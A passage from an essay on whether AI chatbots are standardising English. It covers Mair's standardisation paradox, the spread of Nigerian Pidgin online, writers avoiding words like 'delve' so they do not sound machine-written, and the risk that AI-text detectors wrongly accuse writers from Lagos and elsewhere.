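Mair describes what he calls the standardisation paradox. Standard writing is becoming more uniform and more American, but American non-standard usage is also spreading around the world, and some other non-standard varieties are thriving in unexpected places. If chatbots were repeating the history of standardisation, one might instead expect the standard to gain while everything else declined.

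His proofreading test is an example of the first tendency. He found that the pattern in "prevent this happening" had persisted in collections of British writing going back to the 1930s, but ChatGPT removed it immediately. He concludes that levelling by language models is stronger than regional differences or gradual change, but a test on a single paragraph cannot establish that. Such corrections also change the language only if writers keep accepting them.

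On the second tendency, he argues in *The digital diffusion of pidgin/creoles* that the boom in online writing has raised the prestige of pidgins and creoles, which people used to encounter mainly in speech. Nigerian Pidgin and Jamaican Creole are now prominent in digital media, which gives them a presence in language models that nobody systematically planned. This presence may help explain why the commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested answered Nigerian Pidgin partly in Pidgin.

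Human standardisation mostly threatens the varieties with the least prestige. In Mair's account, language models threaten the other national standards, including British English, because they are close enough to American English for a model to replace them with it. Pidgin may be distinct enough to avoid this. AAE faces both risks because it is stigmatised and close to standard American English.

The paradox is a weaker objection to the comparison than it seems, because human standards have also coexisted with lively vernaculars, as RP did for most of its history. But it does count against the claim that one norm applies to everyone. Testing that claim requires measuring formal and informal writing separately, since the average variation across both could stay the same while formal English became more uniform and informal English more varied.

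### When sounding like a chatbot is embarrassing

People rate a prestige norm highly and try to follow it, or at least wish they could, but many writers now try not to sound like a chatbot. The dispute over *delve* showed how quickly a respectable word can become suspect. Airemionkhale told Ugwuanyi and colleagues that she rewords sentences containing *delve* or *underscore* so that reviewers will recognise her work as human. When she ran a paper she had written without AI through a detector, the paper scored very high for machine writing.

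This is the opposite of what happened to RP, but it concerns the models' style and not their grammar. Readers can look down on a chatbot's style and still insist on the grammar it uses. Airemionkhale avoids *delve* to show that she is human, but she does not change *keeps* to *keep* for that purpose. Journal editors in the same discussion are similarly ambivalent. Mair welcomes the improved language of the manuscripts he sees, but finds their "padding" irritating. Erdocia calls much AI-assisted writing formulaic, but adds that such texts "often get the job done".

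Chatbots may nevertheless change the value of correct grammar. In Bourdieu's terms, prestigious speech is a form of capital, and part of its value comes from the time it takes to acquire. When anyone can produce faultless standard English in seconds, employers can infer less from it about the writer's education. They might then care less about it, or they might equally take it for granted and look for another sign of class or schooling, such as an accent in an interview.

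Some writers are also more likely than others to be suspected of using a language model. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* warns that detectors may wrongly accuse people whose writing resembles that of the annotators. Someone who learned formal English at school in Lagos could lose marks for departing from standard English, but also be suspected of using a model when they write it well. An established American author who leaves an odd phrase in an essay is more likely to be credited with a distinctive style.
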